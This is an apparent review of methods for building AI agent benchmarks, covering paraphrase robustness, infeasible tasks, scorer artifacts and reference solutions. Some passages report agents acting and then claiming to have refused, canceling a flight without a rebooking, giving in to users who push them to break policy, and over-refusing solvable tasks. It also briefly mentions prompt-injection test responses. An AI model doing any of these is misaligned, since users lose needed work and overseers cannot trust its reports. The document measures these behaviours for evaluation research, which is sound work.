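The IBM study has the largest measured drop, and most of it seems to come from the scorer. The study takes its requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes the right tool call. One request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the accepted values for the location are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The paraphrase changes the location to "Miami,FL". Agents then entered "Miami, FL", which is correct but not on the list, so the scorer marked them wrong, although it would have accepted "FL" alone.

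Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70 to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values like this one, and they attribute most of the failures to the evaluation method. The nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, lost an average of 14 points. If the same proportion of the errors added by paraphrasing were mismatches, and every mismatch were a correct value in an unlisted form, the remaining loss would be 1.4 to 4.2 points. This is a rough calculation, and some mismatches were probably genuine errors. The inheritance rule is also limited because a paraphrase can preserve the meaning perfectly and still need a longer list of accepted answers.

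The AgentRobustBench result fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues prohibited changes to names and places, so the values the scorer looked for should have stayed in their original form, and no model lost more than 5 points. But their average pools results for paraphrased requests, typos and reworded tool descriptions, so it could hide a larger effect of paraphrase alone. The margin of error for each model is also about 7 points, so no single model's loss is distinguishable from zero.

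Gupta's results avoid the problem of unlisted arguments because only the final state counts towards success. The tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. When the task descriptions were reworded at the medium level, the share of successful runs fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 95.0% to 88.8% for GPT-4o. Both models are from 2024.

Besides paraphrase, the medium-level descriptions contained irrelevant details and corrections, as when a user names one time and then changes it. These additions make a request harder to follow even if the wording is otherwise the same. They can't explain the whole decline, because Gupta reports that the steepest drop came at the light level, which has only synonyms, reordered constraints and different date formats. But each level has only 160 runs per model, on the same 20 tasks, half of those runs include deliberate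 tool failures, and the whole difference for Gemini is 14 runs.

A scorer that checks the final state still restricts some paraphrases. In one of Gupta's sample tasks, the agent must book a meeting about "Review", and the expected calendar contains exactly that word. If a synonym swap changed the request to "Assessment", an agent that followed it would fail unless the expected calendar changed too.

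*ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports a larger difference in average success, with 97.9% on unaltered tasks and 77.3% under "user-intent" perturbation. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing, because a change to the user's intent may also change the correct answer.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the newest models of the group, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from spring 2026. On τ-bench, most frontier models handled casual rewording well. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, the same kind of rewording markedly lowered several models' performance. The researchers suggest that customer-service tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. In an open web search, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to take different steps, and the error grows with each one.

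Differences between the scorers may also account for part of the gap. GAIA compares the agent's answer with a stored one and allows only some differences in format. If a casual rewording drops an instruction about units or rounding, a correct answer in another form may be marked wrong. The published results don't separate these failures from those where the agent misunderstood the question.

Their measure also doesn't count improvements, because it divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. A model that rises from 50% to 60% scores 1, while one that falls from 60% to 50% scores 0.83. Random variation between runs can therefore look like sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next attempt at the same task.

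Thakur and colleagues counted both gains and losses from rewording, though on single questions without tools. They tested eight open-weight models on school math, harder math and general knowledge, with about 20 rewordings per problem. The scorer accepted equivalent answers, such as "a dozen" for "12". Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of the school math problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

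The last figure reflects a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The result also depends on which language models write, validate and score the variants. With the main set, the tested models lost an average of 45.9% of problems to at least one rewording, compared with 34 to 36% with other sets.

These studies suggest that careful paraphrasing lowers most agents' scores by a few points on tasks with a narrow range of solutions, and that open-ended tasks may be more sensitive. None of the studies fully separates the agent's errors from the scorer's. A benchmark builder can separate them by scoring the same runs twice, once against the original list of accepted values and once with a method that accepts equivalents. Each method gives a drop in score after paraphrasing, and the difference between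 the two drops is the scorer's share. Running the original questions as many times as the paraphrases would show how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

Finding questions that are sensitive to wording takes more than one paraphrase. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, one paraphrase revealed 30% of the questions whose result changed under the full set of paraphrases. Five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

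## Perturbed questions that cannot be answered as asked

A benchmark needs some perturbed questions that cannot be answered as asked, because feasible requests alone would never reveal the damage an agent can do by always trying to comply. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Frontier models canceled the flight, found that no suitable seat existed, and reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight.

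Continuing with an impossible task also costs money. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) when they kept going until they failed as when they stopped early.

### What TOFU's perturbed answers were for

Singh and colleagues say they included "incorrect" questions in GeoLLM-QA because *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that such prompts are among the hardest for an agent to handle. But *TOFU* tests unlearning, which means making a trained model forget part of its training data. It contains no agents and no false prompts.

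Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained small language models on these and then tried to make them forget some of the authors. A model might stop repeating the sentence it had learned but still assign the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. To detect this, they had GPT-4 paraphrase each correct answer and write five perturbed answers, which keep the text's template but change the fact. For a question about the genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, the original and paraphrased answers both give historical fiction, in different words, and a perturbed answer gives romance.

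These answers go into a "truth ratio":

R = (average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the five perturbed answers) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here q is the question, ã is the paraphrased correct answer, â is a perturbed answer, and P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. A low R means that the model still favors the truth. The formula uses a paraphrase because training on the original sentence inflates that sentence's probability. Maini and colleagues then compare the values of R with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors, and unlearning has failed if a statistical test can tell the two sets apart. (The choice of wording matters a great deal. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result depends significantly on which reference answer goes into the calculation.)

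In TOFU, the questions are always genuine, and the perturbed text is a wrong answer used for comparison. GeoLLM-QA borrowed the method of keeping the template and changing a fact, but applied it to the question. This is a reasonable way to write test items, though TOFU provides no evidence about how agents respond to them. Singh and colleagues also assume their 9:1 ratio of correct to incorrect tasks without deriving it. One of TOFU's data splits is 90 to 10, but it separates authors to remember from authors to forget.

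### Five kinds of perturbation

The table applies five kinds of perturbation to the Ancona question. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Example | Correct behavior | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question has Atlantis in place of Ancona | Refuse and explain that the place does not exist | Map unchanged; the reply must name the false premise |
| Missing tool | The platform has no detectors | Refuse the detection; perhaps offer to show the images | No detection results; the reply must name the missing capability |
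| Missing argument | "Detect fishing vessels around the port", with several ports on the map | Ask which port | The missing slot (place) |
| Contradictory constraints | "Plot the vessels on the map, but leave the map as it is" | Point out the conflict and ask | The two constraints; no plotting call |
| Altered environment | A search for Ancona returns a decoy record with the same name, or the detector returns an error | Ask which record is right, or report the error and show the images | The calls up to the problem, and none that depend on it |

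GeoLLM-QA's Atlantis question mixes several of these, which makes a refusal hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues avoid this by building each item as a feasible and an infeasible version with the same starting point. The infeasible version changes exactly one of the request, the environment and the tools, so any difference in the agent's behavior has a single likely cause.

The perturbations are sorted by when an agent can notice the problem. A missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints or an insufficient set of tools should be visible before the first tool call. Tool failures and conflicting evidence appear only during the work, such as when a file's metadata may give its version as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. The perturbations also include high-stakes actions and risks that emerge along the way, where the agent may be able to do what the user asks but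 should check first.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, concentrate on the environment. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, and 182 of them contain altered tool responses. A generator model takes a scenario that works and changes what one tool returns, in one of five ways:

- an error, such as an unavailable service
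- partial data, with fields or records missing
- three to five plausible matches where the agent expects one
- a very long response full of irrelevant detail
- a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in the data that tries to take over the agent

The last two alterations leave the request feasible, so the agent should complete it as usual. A benchmark that expected agents to stop after every alteration would penalize agents that correctly complete these requests.

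### Recording a refusal as a reference

When reference solutions are lists of tool calls, a benchmark builder needs a way to record that the agent should refuse a task. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) represents refusal as a tool call. Its agents have 23 tools for working with maps and data, plus one called reject_task, and the reference solution for an unsolvable task is a single call to reject_task. A scorer can compare this with the agent's calls as it would for any other task. But the call records no reason, so an agent that rejects an unsolvable task because it misunderstood it still passes. The agent can also infer from the tool that some tasks are impossible.

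After each alteration, GuardianAgentBench's generator model rewrites the reference sequence under fixed rules. If a tool returns an error, the model keeps that call and any calls that don't depend on it, and drops the rest. It does the same when a tool returns several matches, because the agent needs clarification before continuing.

Partial data needs different treatment because the calls stay the same and only the correct reply changes. The reference therefore has to include criteria for the reply. In one scenario, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The tool returns three orders, two with a missing value, and a summary that gives the total as five. The agent should report the three orders, leave the missing values blank and mention the discrepancy.

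Liu and colleagues check the actions and the words separately. For tasks that should change something, a program looks for the specific state-changing calls that the agent should have withheld, and a language model judges whether the final reply refuses or asks for clarification. An agent passes only if it does both. Tasks that only ask for information have no such calls, so the judge decides alone. Across all 17 models, the runs on infeasible tasks divided as follows:

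| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent withheld the action and said so | 59.9% |
| It withheld the action without refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| It neither withheld the action nor refused | 19.7% |
| It acted and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. A judge given only the reply would pass it, while a scorer that checks only the final state would pass agents that stopped without telling the user anything.

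### How perturbed questions go wrong

Some requests meant to be unanswerable can in fact be answered. A user who asks for "images taken before 2016 and after 2018" may well want both periods, though the request could be read as a contradiction. The missing-argument example in the table is unanswerable only if the map shows several ports. If only one port is in view, the agent could take the location from the map, which is what GeoLLM-QA was built to test.

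Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens when a program removes tools. They had three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, solve tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each task they found the tools that appeared in every successful run:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

where Sⱼ is the set of tools that model j used. They then deleted C from the available tools. This is a good heuristic but not a proof, because three models can prefer the same tool when another would do. Two annotators examined 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 268 of them, or 94.7%, were infeasible. In the other 15, a remaining tool could replace the missing one. At that rate, the full set contains roughly 30 to 90 feasible tasks, and an agent clever enough to find the substitute loses the point.

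A model may also need no tool at all, for example to work out the area of a small triangle. Cheng and colleagues report that models "successfully completed" hundreds of the infeasible tasks, and in 91 of 100 cases they checked, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorized the answers. However, the reported totals may include wrong answers, because each model's total equals the number of tasks on which it failed to stop.

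People also misjudge whether a request is feasible. Naik and colleagues discarded a scenario in which a customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders. They concluded that no tool could find those orders, because the tool that lists orders has no filter for returns. But the same tool can list all orders, and another gives the return status of any one order, so an agent could apparently check them one by one. The mistake did no harm because they discarded the scenario, but the item would have been wrong if they had kept it as "impossible".

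The other common fault is that more than one response is reasonable. For the GeoBenchX task "Compare the freshwater withdrawal between African countries with and without significant railway networks", Krechetova and Kochedykov accept four solutions. An agent can reject the task because "significant" is undefined, make two separate maps, combine the data in one map, or choose a threshold and compare the groups. Listing several reference solutions is the right remedy here, but an item that accepts both an answer and a refusal is a weak test of whether an agent knows when to refuse.

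The correct response can also depend on the agent's instructions. GeoBenchX tells agents not to ask questions and to infer reasonable values when information is missing, but AgentAbstain counts guessing a missing parameter as a failure. GeoBenchX tells agents to treat data as unavailable if it covers only part of the requested area, whereas in GuardianAgentBench they should report the data they have. Each policy suits some users. The builder has to choose one and state it in the agent's instructions, because the agent can't work out the policy from the question.

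Singh and colleagues don't specify how an agent should respond to GeoLLM-QA's incorrect questions. For the Atlantis question, an agent could refuse at once, offer to use YOLO instead of the imaginary detector NoNet, or search the images and report that it found no Zeppelins. GeoLLM-QA counts a task as successful if the final state matches the reference. These responses could leave the map in different states, only some of which would match.

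### What a 9:1 mix can measure

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share a of GeoLLM-QA's 900 correct tasks and a share p of its 100 incorrect ones. Its overall score is

score = 0.9a + 0.1p

An agent that solves every correct task but never refuses scores 90%, and one that refuses everything scores 10%. The best result in the 2024 paper was about 35%, which Singh and colleagues do not split by type of task. That score could come from an agent that solved 39% of the correct tasks and none of the incorrect ones, or 28% of the correct tasks and all of the incorrect ones.

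Large changes in refusal also barely change the overall score. If p falls by 20 points, the score falls by only 2, and the standard error of a 35% score on 1,000 tasks is about 1.5 points. Benchmark reports therefore have to give the two rates separately, each with its own margin of error. For a 50% success rate on 100 perturbed items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. Halving that error would take 400 items. These figures assume the items are independent, which is optimistic for 100 questions made from 25 templates.

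GeoBenchX has a more even mix, with 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable tasks, and Krechetova and Kochedykov report results for the two groups separately. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. In the table below, the first two columns of results are rates from their paper, and the last two are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Overall, GeoBenchX mix | Overall, 9:1 mix |
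|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% | 48% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 62% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% | 51% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 37% | 45% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43% | 20% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 14% | 33% | 46% |

The ranking of models depends on the share of unsolvable tasks the benchmark's builder happened to include. In the GeoBenchX mix, o3-mini ranks second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sixth, but in a 9:1 mix they swap ranks.

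o3-mini rejected solvable tasks more often than the other models did, so much of its 76% success rate on unsolvable tasks probably reflects a general tendency to refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, kept looking for solutions to unsolvable tasks and took over six more steps than the single call in the reference.

### The agent that did nothing

A larger share of impossible tasks creates a different problem if the scorer looks only at the final state. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer, and the scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The correct final database is then the same as the original, so an agent that changes nothing matches it.

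Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu's slides on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket to show how this can happen. An agent that looks up the ticket and refuses the refund passes, and so does an agent that does nothing, because both leave the database unchanged.

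Several real agents scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran models on 50 of the airline tasks with a general-purpose agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored 30% and o3 scored 20%. An agent that tries to help can fail by making a wrong change to the database, which a do-nothing agent never does. The 38% is therefore a baseline, and a score of 40% on this test is only two points better than doing nothing.

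Template-generated benchmarks can also give credit to an agent that does nothing, as with WorkBench's tasks that need no change. If the reference for each of GeoLLM-QA's 100 incorrect questions is an unchanged map, a do-nothing agent gets 10% of the benchmark right. To prevent this, the scorer can require the agent to look up the relevant record and explain the problem in its reply. Running a do-nothing agent and an always-refuse agent before publication takes little effort and shows how much credit each can earn.

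Liu and colleagues pair feasible and infeasible versions of a task and give credit only if an agent passes both, so an agent that always acts and one that always refuses each score zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability x passes a pair with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 25%.

Impossible requests can also involve pressure from the user. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), 13 of 25 validated τ-bench airline tasks include instructions for the user to push the agent to break the airline's policy. The study calculates how often each agent gives in and plots this against its overall reliability, because an agent with a good score may still yield to persistent customers.

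### How agents did in 2026

AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks. It tested 17 models, the newest of which, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the feasible tasks and 59.1% of the infeasible ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the feasible tasks and 65.4% of the infeasible ones, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0% and was the only model that did better on the infeasible tasks than on the feasible ones.

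Pass rates varied widely with the type of perturbation. Models passed an average of 67% of pairs with an insufficient set of tools but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. A benchmark whose perturbed questions all name imaginary tools may therefore make agents look more careful than they are. Agents also often went ahead despite noticing the problem. When the fault appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence.

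These results are reasonably solid. Three annotators each judged 94 to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs well designed. But each model attempted each task only once, and the confidence intervals are about ±5.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

Cheng and colleagues tested only missing tools and told each model in advance to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it was not. Even so, the nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the infeasible tasks. When Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the rate fell to 2.6%. This drop alone doesn't establish better judgment, since a planner that stops too readily would also lower the rate. The pair's success on the original, feasible tasks would show whether the planner was stopping too readily.

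Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had the best overall score on GuardianAgentBench, 74.8. The published scores combine the ordinary and altered scenarios. Since 398 of the 580 scenarios are ordinary, the model could have succeeded on anywhere from about 20% to 100% of the altered ones.

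## Producing the reference tool sequence for each question

Every value substitution needs its own reference tool sequence, so a benchmark of a thousand items may need hundreds of sequences. Builders have obtained them from a program, a single model run, or several runs that agree, and with the help of formal logic. These methods let through different kinds of mistakes.

### One program per template

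ToolQA's method, writing a program for each template, gives the strongest guarantee of correctness. Zhuang and colleagues built each program as a chain of operators, ordinary Python functions that each do the job of one of the benchmark's 13 tools. The chain receives the same slot values as the question, so it doesn't need to interpret English. For example, LAX is already set as the origin and MDW as the destination before the question is generated. The reference sequence is therefore correct by construction, provided that the chain is right and the question has only one reading, and people check one solution per template rather than one per item.

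The drawback is that a faulty chain spoils a whole family of questions, about 12 on average. Working out two or three answers by hand would reveal most such faults, because a chain that filters on the wrong column fails almost every time. Faults that appear only for some values are harder to find. For example, a chain that reads only the first matching row is right for a route with one flight that day but may be wrong for a route with three.

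ToolQA scores only the final answer, and an agent may use any tools to reach it. But since each operator corresponds to a tool, a builder who needs a reference tool sequence can record one as the chain runs. Slonim and colleagues still used much the same method to compute the GeoKTools answers in 2026. The method works best when every set of values needs the same steps. If some values need an extra lookup, someone has to foresee this and add a branch to the chain.

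### A model solves each question

GeoLLM-QA replaced the program with GPT-4, which worked from similar solved templates under human supervision. For the question about yachts around Barbados, the closest template is presumably the one about fishing vessels around Ancona. GPT-4 can copy the order of the calls and change the arguments, which is much easier than planning a solution from scratch. But it could still drop a filter or pick the wrong category on any of the roughly 900 answerable questions.

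The test results suggest checking the reference sequences for missing calls. When Singh and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on the finished benchmark, more than half of the errors were calls in the reference that the agent left out. They considered this a general weakness of the GPT models of early 2024. The generator model was closely related to these models, so it may have left out calls too, except where a retrieved template included them. A validator can easily miss an omission, because every call in the sequence looks right.

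GPT-4 Turbo's low success rate is another reason to doubt the references. It reached the reference's final state on at most 35% of the tasks, although GPT-4 had produced those references. The retrieved templates and human corrections may have made the generator far more accurate than the agent under test. Alternatively, many questions may allow more than one sensible final state, or many of the references may be wrong. Adding worked examples to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt changed its success rate by less than two points, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. However, those examples, unlike the generator's, don't seem to have been chosen to match each question. A second set of solutions, written by people for a random sample of items, would have shown which explanation was right.

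### Agreement between ten attempts

For GeoLLM-Engine, the same team wanted 100,000 items, far too many for people to validate. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each new question and a solution, and the item then had to pass a test of agreement:

1. GPT-4 Turbo solves its own question ten times.
2. The platform runs all ten solutions from the same starting state.
3. If at least nine of them end in the same final state, that state becomes the reference. Otherwise the item is dropped.

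The test requires a deterministic platform, where the same calls from the same starting state always give the same result. Any difference between the final states must therefore come from the solutions.

Suppose that each attempt is independent and reaches the correct state with probability p. The correct state wins if exactly nine attempts reach it, which can happen in ten ways, or if all ten do. The probability that the item enters the benchmark with a correct reference is

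P = 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Success rate of one attempt (p) | Probability of acceptance (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |

The rule therefore removes most of the hard questions. If a generator wrote 1,000 questions that it solves 95% of the time and 1,000 that it solves half the time, about 914 of the first group and 11 of the second would remain. Hard questions would fall from 50% of the pool to about 1% of the benchmark.

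The rule accepts a smaller share of long tasks, even if no single step is difficult. Suppose a model gets each call right 98% of the time and any wrong call makes the task fail. The model then solves a one-call task with probability 0.98 and an eight-call task with probability 0.85, and the rule accepts 98% of the one-call tasks and 55% of the eight-call tasks.

Singh and colleagues' success rates on GeoLLM-Engine fall with length in the same way. GPT-4 Turbo agents completed over 95% of the tasks that needed one call, but less than 70% of those that needed more than eight, and one of the weaker setups fell below 27%. With p = 0.7, only 15% of the long tasks would pass the acceptance rule. This is a rough guide, because the rates come from items that had already passed the rule, and the agents had different prompts from the generator. Singh and colleagues concluded that benchmarks need more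 complex tasks, but their own rule makes such tasks less likely to be accepted.

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter of this general type can reject usable questions. Choi and colleagues turned the written solutions of math problems into about 12,000 small Python tools. They kept a question automatically if a model solved it in a run that used at least one of the tools made for it. They required tool use because strong models can solve most of these problems without tools, so a correct answer alone would not show that the tools work. For 329 questions, the automatically extracted tools never produced such a run. Choi and colleagues wrote 362 tools by hand for these questions, validated them separately and published the result as a harder test set.

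### Mistakes that ten attempts share

Requiring repeated attempts to agree is very effective at removing random mistakes. If a model has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake on each attempt, the chance of it making that mistake in at least nine of ten attempts is about 2 in 100 billion.

The opposite is true of a mistake the model makes nearly every time. If it misreads a question the same way on 95% of attempts, the formula gives the wrong state the same 91% chance of becoming the reference. More attempts don't help, because they only show more precisely what the model usually does.

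Ten runs of GPT-4 Turbo could all agree even when a question is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues point out that a user who asks for "all car detections in Madrid" may or may not want the suburbs. If the model always draws the boundary around the inner city, its runs will match, and the benchmark will fail any agent that includes the suburbs. A person reading the question would notice the ambiguity.

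Ten attempts can also agree because none of them changed the map, for example if every solution stopped with an error first. A builder should therefore reject items whose final state is the same as the starting state, unless the question is meant to be impossible.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-4 both write and evaluate the references risks bias, and they planned to mix in program-generated items to reduce it. Using several models is another remedy.

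### Recording what the generator did

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of work by producing the solution first and the question last. Its 323 tasks are set in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each simulated product is a database of invented users, songs, meetings and so on.

The generator model, Claude Opus 4.7, works on a temporary copy of this database. It can search all the tables and run code, which the agents under test can't do in the main version of the benchmark. It makes a task as follows:

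1. It looks through the data and chooses something to change.
2. It makes the change, for example by adding songs to a playlist.
3. A program compares the database before and after, and stores the difference as the reference.
4. The generator writes a request that would lead to this change.
5. A rewriting step replaces values that came from the database with the rule that produced them. The request asks for "the unavailable songs in my favorites" instead of listing them, so the agent has to find them itself.

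The reference is a final state rather than a tool sequence, though the generator's calls could be saved too. The state must be reachable, since the generator has just produced it. But the request may not describe the change exactly, which can cause mistakes. For example, if the generator overlooked one unavailable song, an agent that finds them all will fail.

To catch such mismatches, three validators (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1) attempt the request. They have the same full access as the generator but have to work out the change from the request. The task passes if at least two of them make changes consistent with the reference. This is fairly strong evidence, because the average reference contains about 25 changed rows, and two models are unlikely to arrive at the same 25 by accident.

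Hard tasks are much more likely to pass the two-out-of-three rule than the nine-out-of-ten rule. If each validator independently succeeds with probability p, the task passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 0.99 at p = 0.95, 0.90 at p = 0.8 and 0.50 at p = 0.5. The validators' extra access also raises p, because they can search the database directly instead of paging through lists of songs.

One weakness is that Opus 4.7 is both the generator and a validator. Suppose each of the three validators had an independent 20% chance of sharing a particular misreading with the generator. At least two would share it about 10% of the time. But Opus is likely to repeat its own misreading. If it always does, the mistake passes validation whenever either of the other two validators shares it, which happens 36% of the time. Replacing Opus with a model from a fourth developer would remove this problem.

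Models are most likely to share a misreading when a request depends on an exact limit. Zheng and colleagues count 144 of the 323 tasks as requiring a precise judgment about a threshold, ranking, capacity or availability. One task refers to matches played in "the last 30 days", and models may all treat the first day of that period in the same way even if some users would not.

Because the validators have more access than an ordinary agent, they can confirm that the recorded change fits the request, but not that an ordinary agent can find the necessary information. Kimi K3, the best model on the main version, solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with only the ordinary tools, so an agent can reach at least that share of the references. The remaining 12.4% may be hard, faulty or a mixture of the two.

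Zheng and colleagues also removed tasks that a weak model solved easily. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it makes careful validation more important because it can raise the share of faulty tasks. A weak model rarely matches a wrong reference, so the filter rarely removes a faulty task. For example, if 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and the filter removes half of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 5% to 9.5%.

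### Comparing two versions of the rules

The methods so far produce a correct result for each question. Sometimes an agent also has to follow a procedure, such as checking the stock before assigning an item to a customer, and many sequences of calls may be acceptable. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single reference sequence with a set of conditions that any correct sequence must meet.

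They start with a written manual and a list of tools. A language model, GPT-5.4, chooses the tools relevant to a part of the manual and writes a request with specific names and quantities. It then produces two separate translations of the rules:

- The checks are conditions on the agent's calls for this one request. They can require a call, forbid it, or specify that it comes before or after another.
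- The world model describes how each tool works in general. It lists what must be true before a call and what becomes true after it.

Neither translation is assumed to be correct, but if the two disagree, at least one must be wrong. The constraint solver Z3 searches for such disagreements. Given a set of logical conditions, it either finds an example that meets all of them or, if it finishes, proves that none exists.

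One of the examples is a request for a monitor that is in stock. The first set of checks required the agent to call check_inventory and assign_warehouse_picker, but it said nothing about their order. The world model contained this condition for every step i:

tᵢ = assign_warehouse_picker ⇒ inventory_checkedᵢ = true

Here tᵢ is the tool called at step i. The condition says that the agent may assign a warehouse picker only if it has already checked the inventory. Z3 found a sequence that assigned the picker first and checked the inventory afterwards. It passed all the checks but broke the world model's condition. The repair was to add a check on the order, which in logical form is

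⋁ (tᵢ = check_inventory ∧ tⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker), over all i < j

The sequence must include an inventory check at some point before the assignment. The earlier sequence then failed the checks, and the disagreement was gone.

Anand and colleagues search in both directions. The forward search looks for sequences that, as in the example, pass the checks but violate the world model. Finding one suggests that the checks are too loose. For each check, the backward search looks for a sequence that the world model allows but that fails only that check. Finding one suggests that the check is too strict. After each conflict, GPT-5.4 judges whether the checks or the world model is wrong and proposes a repair. A program then applies the repair and runs the solver again. The experiment allowed up to five rounds of repair, and unresolved cases could go to a person.

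If both searches find nothing, the checks and the world model are proven consistent in the ways the searches test, for sequences of up to 16 calls. The proof compares two translations of the manual with each other, so it does not show that either one matches the manual. Anand and colleagues state that the method does not fully certify compliance with the original document and can miss conflicts in longer sequences.

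The main risk is that both translations contain the same mistake, which is quite possible because GPT-5.4 wrote both. The repairs add a second risk, because GPT-5.4 also decides which side to change. If the world model is too loose but GPT-5.4 identifies the checks as the problem, it may delete a correct check, and both sides will then follow the same wrong rule.

In practice this seems to have been rare. Anand and colleagues read all the automatically validated tests and found none in which the same invention appeared in both translations. They removed 12 of the 297 tests for other reasons, such as a check that accepted only one exact string as an argument. A solver can't detect that kind of fault if the world model contains nothing about the string.

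The method discards a lot of work. Only 285 of 703 generated tests, or 41%, reached the final benchmark. The rate was 63% in the three domains taken from τ-bench, which have 13 to 16 tools each, and 31% in the other three, which have 20 to 148. For a long manual on airline cabin safety it was 26%. As with the agreement rule, the cases that are easier to formalize are more likely to survive, although a person could rescue some of the rest. (One of the published counts looks wrong: 57 airline tests passed the backward search, but only 49 are listed as passing the forward search that comes before it.)

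The method also needs a capable model. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, got 11 of 48 cases validated in 13 rounds, while GPT-5.4 got about half of its cases validated in five rounds. Two smaller models struggled even to write the two translations in valid syntax.

### How well a verifier agent catches bad tasks

Few benchmark builders have tested their filter on tasks already known to be good or bad. Keren and colleagues did so for TASTE, their method that starts from a tool sequence and writes a task to fit it. Because the reference sequence exists before the task, the filter has to check whether the task gives an agent enough information to reach the same final state.

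A program first runs the reference calls to check that they work. Then a verifier agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, attempts the task in conversation with a simulated user. It receives the reference calls as hints, but in shuffled order and with some arguments hidden, for example `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`. The hints are partial because the agent could copy a complete solution without engaging with the task, but without any hints it might fail a good task because the task is hard.

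To test the verifier, Keren and colleagues used the known errors in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They counted a task as valid if the corrected edition had left it unchanged, and as invalid if the correction had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instructions. They left out tasks with only minor corrections. This gave 50 airline tasks, 8 of them invalid, and 86 retail tasks, 9 of them invalid.

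Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that are accepted. The verifier had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.75 on the airline tasks, and a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.83 on the retail tasks. Keren and colleagues conclude that a task the verifier accepts is "almost certainly valid".

The retail figures are less reassuring as task counts. A recall of 0.83 means that about 64 of the 77 valid tasks passed. About two invalid tasks must also have passed to give a precision of 0.97 (64 ÷ 66).

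| Retail tasks | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 64 | 13 | 77 |
| Invalid | 2 | 7 | 9 |

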